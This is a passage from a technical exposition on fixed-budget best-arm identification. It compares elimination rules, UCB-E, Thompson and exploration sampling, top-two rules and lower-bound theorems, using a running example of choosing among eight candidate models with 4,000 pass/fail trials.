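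These bounds are more useful for showing how the error changes with the problem. The exponent for the equal split is roughly n divided by K/(smallest gap)², which is 8,889 in the example. For Successive Rejects it is n divided by 4,929, so for large budgets the theory guarantees the same exponent with 55% of the trials. The advantage depends on the candidates being spread out. If all seven rivals were 0.03 behind A, then H2 would itself be 8,889, and the guarantee for Successive Rejects would be worse than the equal split's by the factor L, about 2.2. (A factor of this kind, growing with log K, is the price of not knowing how hard the problem is, as Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved and a later section explains.)

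The case for using Successive Rejects at 4,000 trials therefore has to rest on direct calculation and simulation. Audibert and colleagues simulated seven problems with 4 to 30 pass/fail candidates, including problems with one large group of equally bad candidates, problems with evenly spaced candidates, and one with a single close rival and many weak ones. They set the budget at about H1, and Successive Rejects did substantially better than the equal split in every problem. The theoretical bound was above 1 in all of those simulations too. The running example's budget is slightly larger relative to H1, at 1.4 times.

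### UCB-E and its unknown constant

UCB-E is a version of the upper confidence bound rule for choosing rather than earning (the E stands for exploration). After one trial of each candidate, it computes an index for every candidate,

observed pass rate + √(*a*/s),

where s is the number of trials that candidate has had. The rule runs the candidate with the highest index, updates that index, and repeats until the budget runs out. The developer then adopts the candidate with the highest observed rate, ignoring the bonus term.

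The constant *a* determines how much the rule explores. If *a* is enormous, the bonus swamps the observed rates and the rule turns into the equal split. If *a* is of the order of ln n, the rule is essentially the one for earning reward, whose error falls too slowly as the budget grows. Audibert and colleagues proved that the misidentification probability is at most

2nK × exp(−2*a*/25), for any *a* up to (25/36) × (n − K)/H1.

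More exploration improves the guarantee, but only up to a limit that depends on H1 and hence on the unknown gaps. A candidate with gap Δ receives trials in proportion to *a*/Δ² before its index falls below A's, so the weaker candidates together receive about *a* × H1 trials. If that total exceeds the budget n, the trials run out before A and its closest rivals have had enough. The largest value of *a* that the budget allows is therefore about n/H1.

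At 4,000 trials the limit is *a* ≈ 0.95, and the bound there is about 59,000, which is even less informative than the others. This *a* also looks too low. Since ln 4,000 is about 8.3, the theorem's constant gives less exploration at this budget than an earning rule would, and it overtakes ln n only at around 45,000 trials. In their simulations, Audibert and colleagues used *a* = c × n/H1 with c between 1 and 8, which here gives values from 1.4 to 11.

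The choice of *a* matters. If the observed rates equaled the true ones, *a* = 0.95 would give A about 3,160 trials, B 425 and H 13, while *a* = 5.5 would give A about 1,940, B 790 and H 60. A fixed split with the first set of sizes would confuse A with B about 11% of the time, and one with the second set would do so about 6% of the time.

An unlucky start makes the difference larger. Suppose A passes only 58 of its first 100 trials, which happens less than 1% of the time, and B's observed rate settles at 0.67. With *a* = 0.95, A's index is about 0.68, and B would need more than 16,000 trials before its index fell that low, so A never gets another trial. With *a* = 5.5, A's index is 0.81, and A can be tried again once B has had about 260 trials.

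H1 can be estimated from the data as they come in, but the estimate is unreliable because the smallest gap dominates H1 and is the hardest to measure. After 500 trials each, the observed gap between A and B has a standard error of about 0.03, so an observed gap of 0.01 would not be unusual. It would put H1 at about 20,700, seven times the true value, and cut *a* to 0.13. The rule would then explore far too little, and if A had started badly, the rule would not collect the data needed to correct the mistake. If the estimate of H1 were too low, the rule would run too many trials on weak candidates. Audibert and colleagues could not prove that a version with an estimated H1 attains the same rate, and they did not believe that it does in general.

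They did propose such a version, Adaptive UCB-E, which re-estimates the difficulty at the moments when Successive Rejects would drop a candidate. With its default setting, it beat Successive Rejects in all their simulations. But Shahrampour, Noshad and Tarokh (2016), in *On Sequential Elimination Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, report that it lost to both Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving in the simulations by Karnin and colleagues, with budgets of about H1. Adaptive UCB-E has no guarantee and its simulation results conflict, so it is hard to recommend over a rule that doesn't need to estimate the difficulty. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023), in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, reach a similar view of rules based on confidence bounds in general. They report that these rules usually need prior knowledge of the difficulty, get worse when their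 constants are set by rule of thumb, and do worse than elimination rules in numerical experiments.

### Better schedules for dropping candidates

Successive Rejects can waste trials, as its inventors noticed, because its phase lengths are fixed. It keeps testing a candidate until the end of the phase even when that candidate will obviously be eliminated next. In the example, H gets 225 trials, although far fewer would show that it is not the best. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere proposed Continuous Rejects, which can drop a candidate after any trial once it trails the others by more than a continually updated threshold. They proved a better error rate for it than for Successive Rejects.

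Khair and Komiyama keep the fixed phases and change only their lengths. In the proof above, it was enough for A to score below one of the worst remaining candidates. But the rule drops A only if A scores below every survivor at once, which is much less likely when there are many of them. Early eliminations are therefore safer than the original schedule assumes and need fewer trials. With s survivors, Khair and Komiyama set each one's running total in proportion to

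2s/(s − 1)².

This gives the finalists about 12 times as many trials as the first candidate eliminated, compared with 4 times under the original schedule. In the example, the first candidate is eliminated after 107 trials and the third-placed one after 491, while the finalists get 1,308 each. The chance of choosing B over A in the final drops to 5%. The chance that A is eliminated earlier rises to between 2% and 3%, and the total chance of not choosing A is about 7%.

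For normally distributed scores with equal variances, they proved that the new schedule achieves at least 11/12 of the best error rate that any rule could guarantee relative to H1. The original schedule's share of that best rate approaches one quarter as the number of candidates grows. Both results concern the worst case and very large budgets. In their simulations at realistic budgets, the new schedule often performed much better, but they also show a case in which dropping candidates so early hurt its performance.

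Shahrampour and colleagues had earlier made the schedule's steepness adjustable. They divide the budget by the number of survivors raised to a power p, so that p = 1 gives Successive Rejects and a larger p leaves more trials for the last round. With p = 2, the finalists in the example would get 1,284 trials each, nearly the same as under Khair and Komiyama's schedule. The bound on the error probability falls from 12.5 to 2.2, which is still uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

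They advise using p above 1 when only a few candidates are serious rivals and p below 1 when nearly all of them are about equally close to the best. They tested this with 40 and 120 candidates. When the best candidate had a pass rate of 0.70 and every rival had 0.60, p = 0.75 and ordinary Successive Rejects did best, ahead even of UCB-E with the correct H1. When there were few close rivals, values of p from 1.35 to 2 generally beat both Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving. A developer rarely knows in advance which case applies, although candidates that survived an earlier screening are probably about equally close to the best.

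### Which rule to use

The table summarises the example. The last column counts every way of missing A, including early elimination and losing to C.

| Rule | Rounds | Trials per finalist | Chance of confusing A with B in the final | Total chance of missing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 1 | 500 | 15% | 18% |
| Sequential Halving, new trials only | 3 | 666 | 12% | 13% |
| Successive Rejects | 7 | 900 | 8.5% | 10% |
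| Sequential Halving, all trials pooled | 3 | 1,165 | 6% | 8% |
| Successive Rejects, Khair and Komiyama's schedule | 7 | 1,308 | 5% | 7% |

The equal split is the natural choice when there are only two candidates or when all the results have to come from one overnight run. It is also reasonable when the developer expects all the candidates to be nearly tied. *Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) cites a result that no other rule beats the equal split on every problem. A developer who chooses an elimination rule is therefore betting that some candidates are clearly worse than the rest, which seems likely for a mixed list of models or prompts.

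When there are only a handful of candidates and results come back quickly, Successive Rejects works well and needs no tuning, though Khair and Komiyama's schedule is probably the better default if only one or two candidates are close to the best. UCB-E makes sense only if the developer can estimate the gaps well, perhaps from many similar earlier comparisons, and can wait for each result before starting the next trial. In the example, the developer would have to make thousands of decisions one after another, on hardware that could grade hundreds of answers at once.

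Sequential Halving is the easiest elimination rule to run in parallel, because the developer has to look at the results only three times. If the hardware imposes a fixed batch size, a batch may straddle two rounds, and the rule then has to promote some candidates before others have finished. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, solve this by completing one candidate's quota before starting the next one's, and by promoting only from the candidates that have finished. They proved that this version picks exactly the same winner as the one-at-a-time rule if the number of batches is at least

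log₂ K (rounded up) × the larger of 4 and K/(batch size).

For eight candidates, that is 12 batches of about 334 trials each. The number of batches doesn't grow with the budget, so a developer with ten times as many trials could still use 12 batches, each ten times as large.

All of these rules give equal numbers of trials to the survivors, which suits pass/fail scores because their variances are similar (0.21 for A and 0.25 for G). The variances of graded scores can differ much more, for example when one candidate earns about the same partial credit on every task and another gets either full marks or nothing. Lalitha and colleagues adapted Sequential Halving by allocating each round's trials in proportion to the candidates' variances, so that all the observed means are equally precise. When the variances are unknown, their rule starts each round with some equal sampling and then uses high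 estimates of the variances, to avoid neglecting a candidate that only looks consistent. It beat earlier rules in most of their tests, which used simulated scores and film ratings. It would change little in the running example, reducing A's share of the first round from 166 trials to about 149.

The number of candidates matters more. With the 56 combinations of model and token limit from the previous section, Successive Rejects would need 55 phases, giving 18 trials to the first candidate eliminated and 480 to each finalist. Sequential Halving would need only six rounds, but it would drop half of the combinations after 11 trials each, so few that a good combination could easily be eliminated in the first round. Each finalist would end with 675 trials if the developer pooled the results from all rounds.

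Sequential Halving can't start unless the budget covers at least one trial per candidate in every round, which means 10,000 trials for 1,000 candidates. Hwang and Park designed Box Thirding for very long lists and for budgets unknown in advance. It compares candidates three at a time, advances the best for more trials, discards the worst, and defers the middle one for a later comparison. Half the candidates eventually advance, as in Sequential Halving, because a third advance at once, a third of the deferred ones advance the next time, and so on. The experimenter can stop at any point and take the leading candidate. If the budget runs out before every candidate has been adequately tested, the best one may never have been considered, and giving the leaders more trials can't correct that.

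## Assigning trials by each candidate's probability of being best

An elimination rule gives every surviving candidate the same number of trials and dropped candidates none. In the third phase of Successive Rejects, for example, C and D get 42 new trials each, although C will usually look much more likely to be the best by then. Bayesian rules instead use the results so far to calculate the probability that each candidate is the best, and divide the next trials according to those probabilities.

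### From results to probabilities

The calculation starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the developer believes about a candidate's pass rate before seeing any results. A Beta distribution is convenient for pass/fail trials. It covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b, with a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) treats all pass rates as equally likely. After each wave (a batch of trials whose results arrive together), the developer adds the number of passes to a and the number of failures to b. The updated distribution is called the posterior. If A passes 70 of its first 100 trials, a Beta(1, 1) prior becomes a Beta(71, 31) posterior, with a mean of 0.696 and a standard deviation of 0.045.

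A Beta(a, b) prior carries as much weight as a + b real trials, so Beta(1, 1) hardly matters after the first hundred trials. A developer with older results could start A at Beta(70, 30), which would carry as much weight as 100 new trials, but this is risky if the older test was easier.

To find each candidate's probability of being best, p, a computer draws one random pass rate from each candidate's posterior and records which candidate has the highest rate. It repeats this, say, 10,000 times, and the fraction of repetitions in which A has the highest rate is a good estimate of A's p.

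The same updating also works for evaluating a single language model. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompts a model passes reliably. They put a Beta prior on its pass rate for each prompt, so their arms are prompts rather than candidate models. On two benchmarks for AI agents, choosing each next prompt by how much it should reduce the uncertainty took 43–44% fewer outputs than spreading outputs evenly across prompts. The method had little advantage on a set of harmful requests, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

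### Thompson sampling and its correction for choosing

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, gives each candidate a share of the trials equal to its probability p of being best. For each trial, it draws one pass rate from each candidate's posterior and tests the candidate with the highest draw. The rule works well for earning reward during the trials because it quickly concentrates on the candidate that looks best.

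This concentration is a drawback when the goal is to choose a candidate. *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification* (Russo, 2016) notes that once A has a 95% probability of being the best, the rule tests another candidate only about once in 20 trials. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the other candidates, which now get hardly any trials, so resolving it takes very long. Thompson sampling also has logarithmic cumulative regret, so by the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues, its final error can fall only polynomially as the budget grows.

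Kasy and Sautmann designed exploration sampling to fix this. A candidate's share of the next wave is

share(i) = p(i) × (1 − p(i)) / Σ p(j) × (1 − p(j)),

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The products are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which add up to 0.54, so the shares are 44%, 39% and 17%. Thompson sampling would use 60%, 30% and 10%. The difference grows as the leader pulls ahead. At 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, exploration sampling still gives the runner-up 40% of the trials, ten times as many as Thompson sampling does.

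No candidate gets more than half the trials. Each rival's 1 − p is at least as large as the leader's p, so the rivals' values of p(1 − p) add up to at least the leader's. With only two candidates, these values are equal and the rule splits the trials equally. Kasy and Sautmann also give an intuitive way to arrive at the formula, which is to run Thompson sampling but redraw whenever it picks the same candidate twice in a row. In the long run, each candidate's share is then proportional to p(1 − p).

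In the running example, suppose the first wave gives each candidate 100 trials and every observed rate equals the true rate. The table shows roughly how the two rules would divide a second wave of 800 trials.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F, G and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the best | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| Trials under Thompson sampling | 440 | 200 | 110 | 20 | 20 | almost 0 |
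| Trials under exploration sampling | 330 | 250 | 160 | 30 | 30 | almost 0 |

At this stage the two rules differ only moderately. With a much larger first wave, A's p would be close to 1. Thompson sampling would then give A nearly the whole second wave, while exploration sampling would split it about equally between A and B.

### Top-two rules

Russo had already proposed a family of rules with the same purpose, in a paper published in a journal in 2020. Each rule picks a leader and a challenger, then randomly chooses which of them to test. The only setting is the probability of testing the leader, which is one half by default.

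In top-two probability sampling, the leader has the highest p and the challenger has the second highest. Top-two value sampling also considers how much better than the others each candidate is likely to be. Top-two Thompson sampling picks the leader by an ordinary Thompson draw, then draws again until a different candidate comes up and makes that one the challenger. If a fair coin decides which of the two gets each trial, candidates with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 receive 46%, 39% and 15% of trials, almost the same as under exploration sampling. Top-two probability sampling would give 50% each to the first two and nothing to the third.

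If B has had more trials than it needs, its p falls below C's, and these rules give the next trials to C until the evidence against both is about equally strong. Russo simulated five pass/fail candidates with rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and counted the trials needed for one candidate's p to reach a chosen level. The top-two rules needed fewer than half as many trials as the equal split. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more trials than top-two Thompson sampling to reach 0.95, and over 250% more to reach 0.99. This experiment measures how many trials it takes to reach a given confidence, which is closer to the fixed-confidence problem than to the fixed-budget one.

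Russo also proved that the posterior probability that a wrong candidate is best falls exponentially under each top-two rule. With the right coin bias, the exponent is the best any rule can achieve. That bias depends on the unknown pass rates, but a fair coin always achieves at least half of the best exponent, and usually more. For A to H, by the normal approximation, the ideal long-run share for A is about 43%, and using 50% instead lowers the exponent by about 2%.

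*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to any scores between 0 and 1 and shows that the leader can be the candidate with the highest observed mean. Its guarantees are for fixed confidence, so they don't bound the error after 4,000 trials.

Kasy and Sautmann prefer exploration sampling when trials come in waves. Top-two probability sampling would assign an entire wave to two candidates, and its shares are unstable early on, when it is still unclear which two those should be. Exploration sampling also doesn't require choosing how often to try the leading candidate rather than the runner-up.

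### Three simulated experiments

Kasy and Sautmann tested their rule using success rates and sample sizes from three published development experiments, which studied water treatment in Zambia, seasonal migration in Bangladesh and malaria treatment in Kenya. They treated the measured success rates as the true ones and simulated each experiment 100,000 times per rule, with 2, 4 or 10 waves. The table shows how often each rule chose the best treatment in the ten-wave simulations, followed by the average simple regret in percentage points (in brackets).

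| Experiment | Total sample | Equal split | Thompson sampling | Exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia | about 1,000 | 93.3% (0.51) | 98.2% (0.13) | 98.9% (0.08) |
| Bangladesh | about 1,870 | 74.9% (0.54) | 80.1% (0.43) | 82.0% (0.39) |
| Kenya | about 2,160 | 52.9% (0.85) | 58.9% (0.61) | 59.2% (0.60) |

The gain was largest in the Zambian experiment, where the treatments were roughly evenly spaced in effectiveness. In Bangladesh two treatments were nearly tied, so the better one was hard to find, but choosing the other made little difference. Two waves achieved most of the improvement. In the Zambian case they raised the success rate of exploration sampling to 97.8%, so a developer who can look at the results only once before the end should still consider adapting the assignment of trials.

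Thompson sampling performed nearly as well as exploration sampling in all three cases, and in Kenya the difference was negligible. It gives the runners-up few trials, but this does little harm when there are only one or two thousand trials in total. It also had the lowest regret during the trial, 4.2 percentage points per participant in Zambia, compared with 7.0 for exploration sampling and 17.8 for the equal split. A developer who tests on live users might reasonably choose it for that reason.

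The simulations did not include an elimination rule, so they are no evidence that exploration sampling beats Successive Rejects or Sequential Halving. The real differences between treatments were also probably somewhat smaller than the simulated ones, because noise tends to spread out measured success rates.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. *A Comparison of Methods for Adaptive Experimentation* (2022) found that exploration sampling was the best of three Bayesian rules at distinguishing between treatments, and that the relative performance of Thompson sampling depended on how participants were distributed over the waves. In *AExGym* (2024), a collection of test problems based on real data, the equal split had lower regret than the adaptive rules in a task of choosing sites for a programme. In another task, Thompson sampling, top-two Thompson sampling and UCB beat the equal split by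 similar margins.

### The field trial in India

Kasy and Sautmann also used exploration sampling in practice. Precision Agriculture for Development, a charity that gives farmers advice by phone, wanted to know how best to enrol rice farmers in one Indian state. It compared six ways of making an automated call. Each used one of two times of day and sent a text message one hour ahead, up to 24 hours ahead, or not at all. A call succeeded if the farmer answered five questions. The charity set aside 10,000 phone numbers and, from 3 June 2019, called them in 17 waves of up to 600, usually two days apart. All six methods started with a uniform prior.

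| Call time | Text message | Calls | Success rate | Probability of being the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | 1 hour ahead | 3,931 | 19.3% | 0.754 |
| 10 am | 24 hours ahead | 2,234 | 17.9% | 0.073 |
| 6:30 pm | 24 hours ahead | 1,485 | 18.0% | 0.126 |
| 6:30 pm | 1 hour ahead | 1,081 | 16.8% | 0.027 |
| 10 am | none | 903 | 16.1% | 0.009 |
| 6:30 pm | none | 366 | 14.5% | 0.011 |

The method with the lowest success rate had a slightly higher probability of being the best than the method with the second-lowest rate, because its rate was estimated from 366 calls rather than 903, so it was less certain.

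An equal split would have given each method 1,667 calls, and the difference between the winner and either of its closest rivals would have had a standard error of about 1.35 percentage points. The adaptive rule reduced that standard error to about 1.2 points for the evening call with a message 24 hours ahead, and to about 1.0 for the morning one. Overall, 18.0% of the calls succeeded, compared with an estimated 17.2% under an equal split.

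These gains are useful but modest. The trial shows that a small organisation can run the rule on a two-day schedule, but nobody knows the true success rates, so we can't tell whether the rule chose correctly. The winner had only a 75% probability of being the best method.

### The optimality theorem and its correction

The original article also contained a theorem about exploration sampling with an unlimited number of waves. According to the theorem, the best candidate eventually gets half of all trials, and the other candidates' shares settle where the evidence against each of them is equally strong. The theorem's final claim was that expected simple regret falls exponentially, at the fastest rate possible for any rule that gives half its trials to the best candidate.

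Ariu and colleagues showed in September 2021 that the claim about regret is false. Their counterexample uses a lower bound by Carpentier and Locatelli, which the next section explains. In November, Kasy and Sautmann (2021) accepted the objection in *Correction regarding "Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice"*. They noted that the counterexample requires more than e⁸⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁴⁷, but presumed that counterexamples with fewer candidates exist. Goldberger (2026) has since proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* that with three or more candidates, no single rule can achieve, on every problem, the error rate of the best fixed split of trials chosen with knowledge of the true means.

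The results about trial shares still hold, as does a result about the posterior. In almost every run, the posterior probability that a candidate other than the true best is best falls exponentially, and no rule that gives half its trials to the best candidate can make it fall faster. Proving this took additional work because Russo's theorem excluded pass rates arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, which a Beta prior allows.

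The corrected theorem therefore concerns posterior expected regret, which is the regret of the chosen candidate averaged over the posterior after one particular experiment. Kasy and Sautmann proved that this regret is at most 1 − p for the truly best candidate, so it falls exponentially too. Expected simple regret, the measure used so far, is instead an average over many repetitions of the experiment with the same true pass rates. A few repetitions that end in a bad choice can dominate that average, even if the posterior concentrates on the best candidate in nearly all the others.

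Ariu and colleagues proposed a hybrid measure that multiplies each candidate's true gap by its posterior probability of being the best. They proved that exploration sampling is optimal for this measure among rules that give half their trials to the best candidate. The measure is mainly of theoretical interest, because a developer who knew the true gaps would not need the experiment.

### Why good trial shares don't guarantee a low error rate

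The original proof wrongly treated shares that converge as if they were fixed in advance. The correction gives a counterexample, adapted here to candidates A to H. Suppose a rule usually splits its n trials equally, but with probability 1/n gives all of them to H. As n grows, the exception becomes rarer, so the shares converge to one eighth each. When the exception occurs, the developer has no data on A to G and can at best guess among them, with a 6/7 chance of missing A. The error probability is therefore at least about 0.86/n, which falls only polynomially. At 80,000 trials, the exception adds about 11 errors per million experiments, while an equal split would confuse A with B only about 2.4 times per million.

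The corrected theorem guarantees convergence in almost every run, which is stronger but still not enough. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes a rule that draws a random number, gives that many trials to a single candidate, and then switches to top-two Thompson sampling. Every run eventually recovers from its bad start, but at any given budget some runs have not, and their share may shrink slowly as the budget grows.

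These rules are artificial, but exploration sampling can have bad starts too. Suppose A has the same unlucky start as in the UCB-E example, with 58 passes in 100 trials, while the other candidates score at their true rates. A's probability of being the best is then about 3%, and it gets about 5% of the next 800 trials, or 40 trials, compared with 100 under an equal split. A candidate with worse early luck gets fewer trials in which to recover. Wang and colleagues explain that this dependence between the results and the allocation makes the error rates of adaptive rules hard to derive.

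Even unlimited computing power would not remove the problem. *Suboptimal Performance of the Bayes Optimal Algorithm in Frequentist Best Arm Identification* (Komiyama, 2022) studied the rule that minimises expected regret averaged over the prior, which is practically impossible to compute exactly. For some fixed set of true means, the rule's regret falls only polynomially as the budget grows, so Successive Rejects does far better when the budget is large enough.

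The ideal Bayesian rule allows this because near ties dominate the average regret over the prior. The chance that the top two candidates are within about 1/√n of each other is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and choosing the wrong one then adds regret of about 1/√n. Near ties therefore contribute regret of order 1/n to the average, and *Rate-optimal Bayesian Simple Regret in Best Arm Identification* (2021) proved that the average can't fall faster than that. An unlucky start that is rarer still adds little to this average, so the rule uses few trials to guard against it. For a developer who makes many such choices, the average over plausible problems may well be the more relevant standard.

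A larger first wave makes unlucky starts much rarer. A scores 0.58 or less about 0.7% of the time in 100 trials, but only about 0.007% of the time in 225, the length of the first phase of Successive Rejects. However, the larger wave uses 1,000 more trials, more than half of them on D to H. In Kasy and Sautmann's simulations, ten small waves did better than two large ones, which suggests that at budgets of a few thousand trials, adapting early helps more than the extra protection against unlucky starts.

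## What no allocation rule can guarantee

An adaptive rule has to estimate the best way to divide the trials from the results of those same trials. Theorists measure the resulting loss in performance by comparing the rule with the static oracle, an imaginary experimenter who knows the true means and fixes the best split in advance, but must still adopt the candidate with the highest observed mean.

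### The static oracle

Suppose an experimenter gives each candidate i a fixed share w(i) of the n trials, and the scores are normally distributed with the same variance σ². The chance that rival j ends up ahead of the best candidate, A, then shrinks roughly like exp(−n × r(j)), where

r(j) = [w(A) × w(j) / (w(A) + w(j))] × gap(j)² / (2σ²).

The term in square brackets is largest when A and j share all the trials equally. As n grows, the rival with the smallest r(j) causes nearly all the mistakes, so that value is the error exponent of the whole split. The static oracle chooses the shares that maximize it. Qin (2023), in *Open Problem*, credits this analysis to Glynn and Juneja (2004), whose version also covers other distributions by replacing the squared gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how unlikely it is that data from one distribution will look like data from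 another.

The best split makes r(j) equal for all rivals, so close rivals get many trials and distant ones get very few. If all eight candidates had the same variance, the oracle would divide 4,000 trials among them roughly as follows.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Static oracle | 1,720 | 1,680 | 370 | 80 | 80 | 35 | 20 | 12 |

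The oracle's exponent is 3.4 times that of the equal split, so at very large budgets the equal split needs 3.4 times as many trials as the oracle for a similar error rate. Successive Rejects has an exponent 1.8 times that of the equal split, and Khair and Komiyama's schedule has one 2.6 times that of the equal split.

The equal split can't fall much further behind than this. With eight candidates, it gives A and B an eighth of the budget each, while even an oracle that tested only those two could give each of them only half. If the variances are equal, the equal split therefore needs at most 4 times as many trials as the oracle. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) proves a general limit of K times as many trials for K candidates. The limit also holds for other questions, such as whether any candidate falls below a minimum standard. For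 that question, the equal split can need K times as many trials as the oracle, and no rule has a better worst case.

### Why learning the split uses trials

The oracle gives H 12 trials because it already knows that H is poor. A rule without this knowledge must also allow for a second problem, in which H's true rate is 0.95 and the other rates are unchanged. If the rule gives H only 0.3% of the trials when H is poor, it will sometimes make a serious mistake when H is excellent, because H may do badly in its few early trials and the rule will then treat it as poor.

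The chance of this gives an upper limit on the rule's exponent in the second problem:

(H's share of trials in the first problem) × (0.95 − 0.45)² / (2σ²).

When H gets 0.3% of the trials in the first problem, this limit is about a tenth of the oracle's exponent for the second problem. To match the oracle there, the rule would have to give H about 3% of its trials in the first problem, or 120 out of 4,000 instead of 12. The same reasoning applies to every other candidate that might have turned out to be excellent, and the extra trials for all of them must come from the same budget.

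Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere analyze the error of an adaptive rule using two exponents. The first measures how unlikely the rule is to produce a particular split of the budget, and the second measures how unlikely a wrong choice is under that split. A mistake with that split requires both events, so its exponent is at least the larger of the two. The danger comes from splits that are fairly likely both to arise and to produce a wrong choice. The static oracle avoids this because its split doesn't depend on the data.

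Having to learn how to split trials among the arms does much less harm under fixed confidence, where the rule can keep sampling. An unlucky start makes the run longer, but such starts are rare and hardly affect the average number of trials. Under a fixed budget, the rule may run out of trials before it recovers, so even very rare bad starts can cause most of the errors.

### The price of not knowing the difficulty

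Carpentier and Locatelli proved that this cost is unavoidable. They measure difficulty by H1 without the best candidate's own term, which is 1,797 in the example. For every rule, and for large enough budgets and difficulties, there is some problem on which

misidentification probability ≥ (1/6) × exp(−400n / (H1 × ln K)).

A rule given H1 in advance could achieve an error of about exp(−n/H1), ignoring constants. Without H1, every rule needs about ln K times as many trials to reach that error on at least one problem. The guarantee for Successive Rejects contains nearly the same factor (for eight candidates, L is 2.2 and ln 8 is 2.1), so only its constants can be improved in the worst case.

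The proof uses K pass/fail problems that differ only in which candidate is best. In the baseline, one candidate passes half the time and the others less often. Each of the other problems swaps the pass and failure rates of one weaker candidate, which lifts its pass rate above one half. If that candidate's pass rate was far below one half, the new problem is easy, and a good rule should almost never fail on it. To achieve this, the rule must test the candidate often enough in the baseline, where it is poor. Carpentier and Locatelli chose the rates so that these requirements add up to about ln K times the budget. Knowing the full list of problems would not help, because the developer still wouldn't know which one they faced.

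The constants make the bound useless for calculating actual error rates. For eight candidates and a difficulty of up to 1,797, the theorem applies only with at least about 53,000 trials, where the lower bound is below e⁻⁵⁶⁰⁰. The result concerns problems with many candidates fairly close to the best, so it doesn't imply that every problem has the extra factor.

### From 10³⁴⁷ candidates to three

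In the fixed-confidence setting, theorists have a formula for the smallest number of trials each problem requires as the permitted error rate approaches zero, and a single rule achieves that minimum on every problem. They call such a formula a complexity. Qin asked whether the fixed-budget setting has one too.

The static oracle makes it easier to determine whether a complexity exists. Its split is a possible rule, although nobody could know when to use it, so the best achievable exponent on each problem is at least as large as the oracle's. If no single rule can match the oracle on every problem, then no single rule can achieve the best exponent on every problem, and no complexity exists.

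The first counterexample, by Ariu and colleagues, needed more than 10³⁴⁷ candidates because it used the large constants in Carpentier and Locatelli's bound. Degenne proved that, with K candidates and normally distributed scores, every rule has some problem on which it needs at least (3/80) × ln K times as many trials as the oracle. This factor exceeds 1 only when K is above e^(80/3), or about 380 billion. He also proved that no complexity exists for two pass/fail candidates, but his proof relies on candidates that pass at most about once in a billion trials.

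In July 2026, Goldberger reduced the number to three. The proof covers pass/fail scores, normal scores with a known variance, and other standard families with one unknown parameter. It starts from a baseline problem in which candidates 1 and 2 are close together and each later candidate is much further behind than the one before. In one variant, candidate 2 overtakes candidate 1, and in each of the others, a later candidate becomes the best.

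As in the example with H, the shares that a rule uses in the baseline limit its exponent in each variant. When candidate j becomes the best, it has j − 1 rivals at nearly the same distance, and all the others are much further away. The oracle must divide its trials between j and these rivals, so its exponent is 1/(1 + √(j − 1))² of what it would be if every trial went to j and the rivals' means were known. To match the oracle's exponent in that variant, a rule must give candidate j this share of its trials in the baseline. The table lists the required shares for eight candidates.

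| Variant that the rule must be ready for | Share of trials needed in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Candidate 2 overtakes candidate 1 | 100% (for 1 and 2 together) |
| Candidate 3 jumps to the top | 17.2% |
| Candidate 4 jumps to the top | 13.4% |
| Candidate 5 jumps to the top | 11.1% |
| Candidate 6 jumps to the top | 9.5% |
| Candidate 7 jumps to the top | 8.4% |
| Candidate 8 jumps to the top | 7.5% |
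| Total | 167% |

A rule can allocate only 100% of its trials, so it falls short in at least one variant, and the best compromise divides every share by 1.67. In that variant the rule's exponent is at most 60% of the oracle's, so it needs at least about 1.67 times as many trials to reach the same exponent. The factor is 1.17 with three candidates and grows with the number of candidates K at least as fast as 1 + ln(K)/8.

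The theorem doesn't show that any single problem is hard for every rule, and a rule may still match the oracle on A to H. For eight candidates with normal scores and equal variances, the best possible worst-case factor is between 1.67 and 4, the factor for an equal split. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere report that one published rule was designed to achieve the best worst case, but its inventors could run it only on simple problems with three candidates.

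### When an equal split can be beaten

No allocation rule is best on every problem. With two pass/fail candidates, Wang, Ariu and Proutiere (2023) proved in *On Universally Optimal Algorithms for A/B Testing* that any rule with a better exponent than the equal split for some pairs of pass rates must have a worse exponent for others.

If two candidates have pass rates of 0.70 and 0.67, a mistake in a large experiment is most likely when both observed rates end up near 0.685, a near tie. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere show that a rule must split the trials evenly in near ties, or it will do worse than the equal split on some other pair of rates. A rule that avoids doing worse acts like the equal split in the situation that causes most mistakes, so it gives no better protection against them.

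An equal split loses little when trials are pass/fail. For pass rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the split with the best exponent is about 47% to 53%, which would save only about 0.3% of the trials. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of A/B Testing*, likewise found that the equal split is not optimal for two pass/fail options but is advisable in practice. An unequal split can help more with graded scores. If one candidate's scores have twice the standard deviation of the other's, giving it two thirds of the trials saves 10% of the trials an equal split would need. For normal scores with known variances, this split is optimal whatever the means are, so the developer can set it in advance and a complexity does exist.

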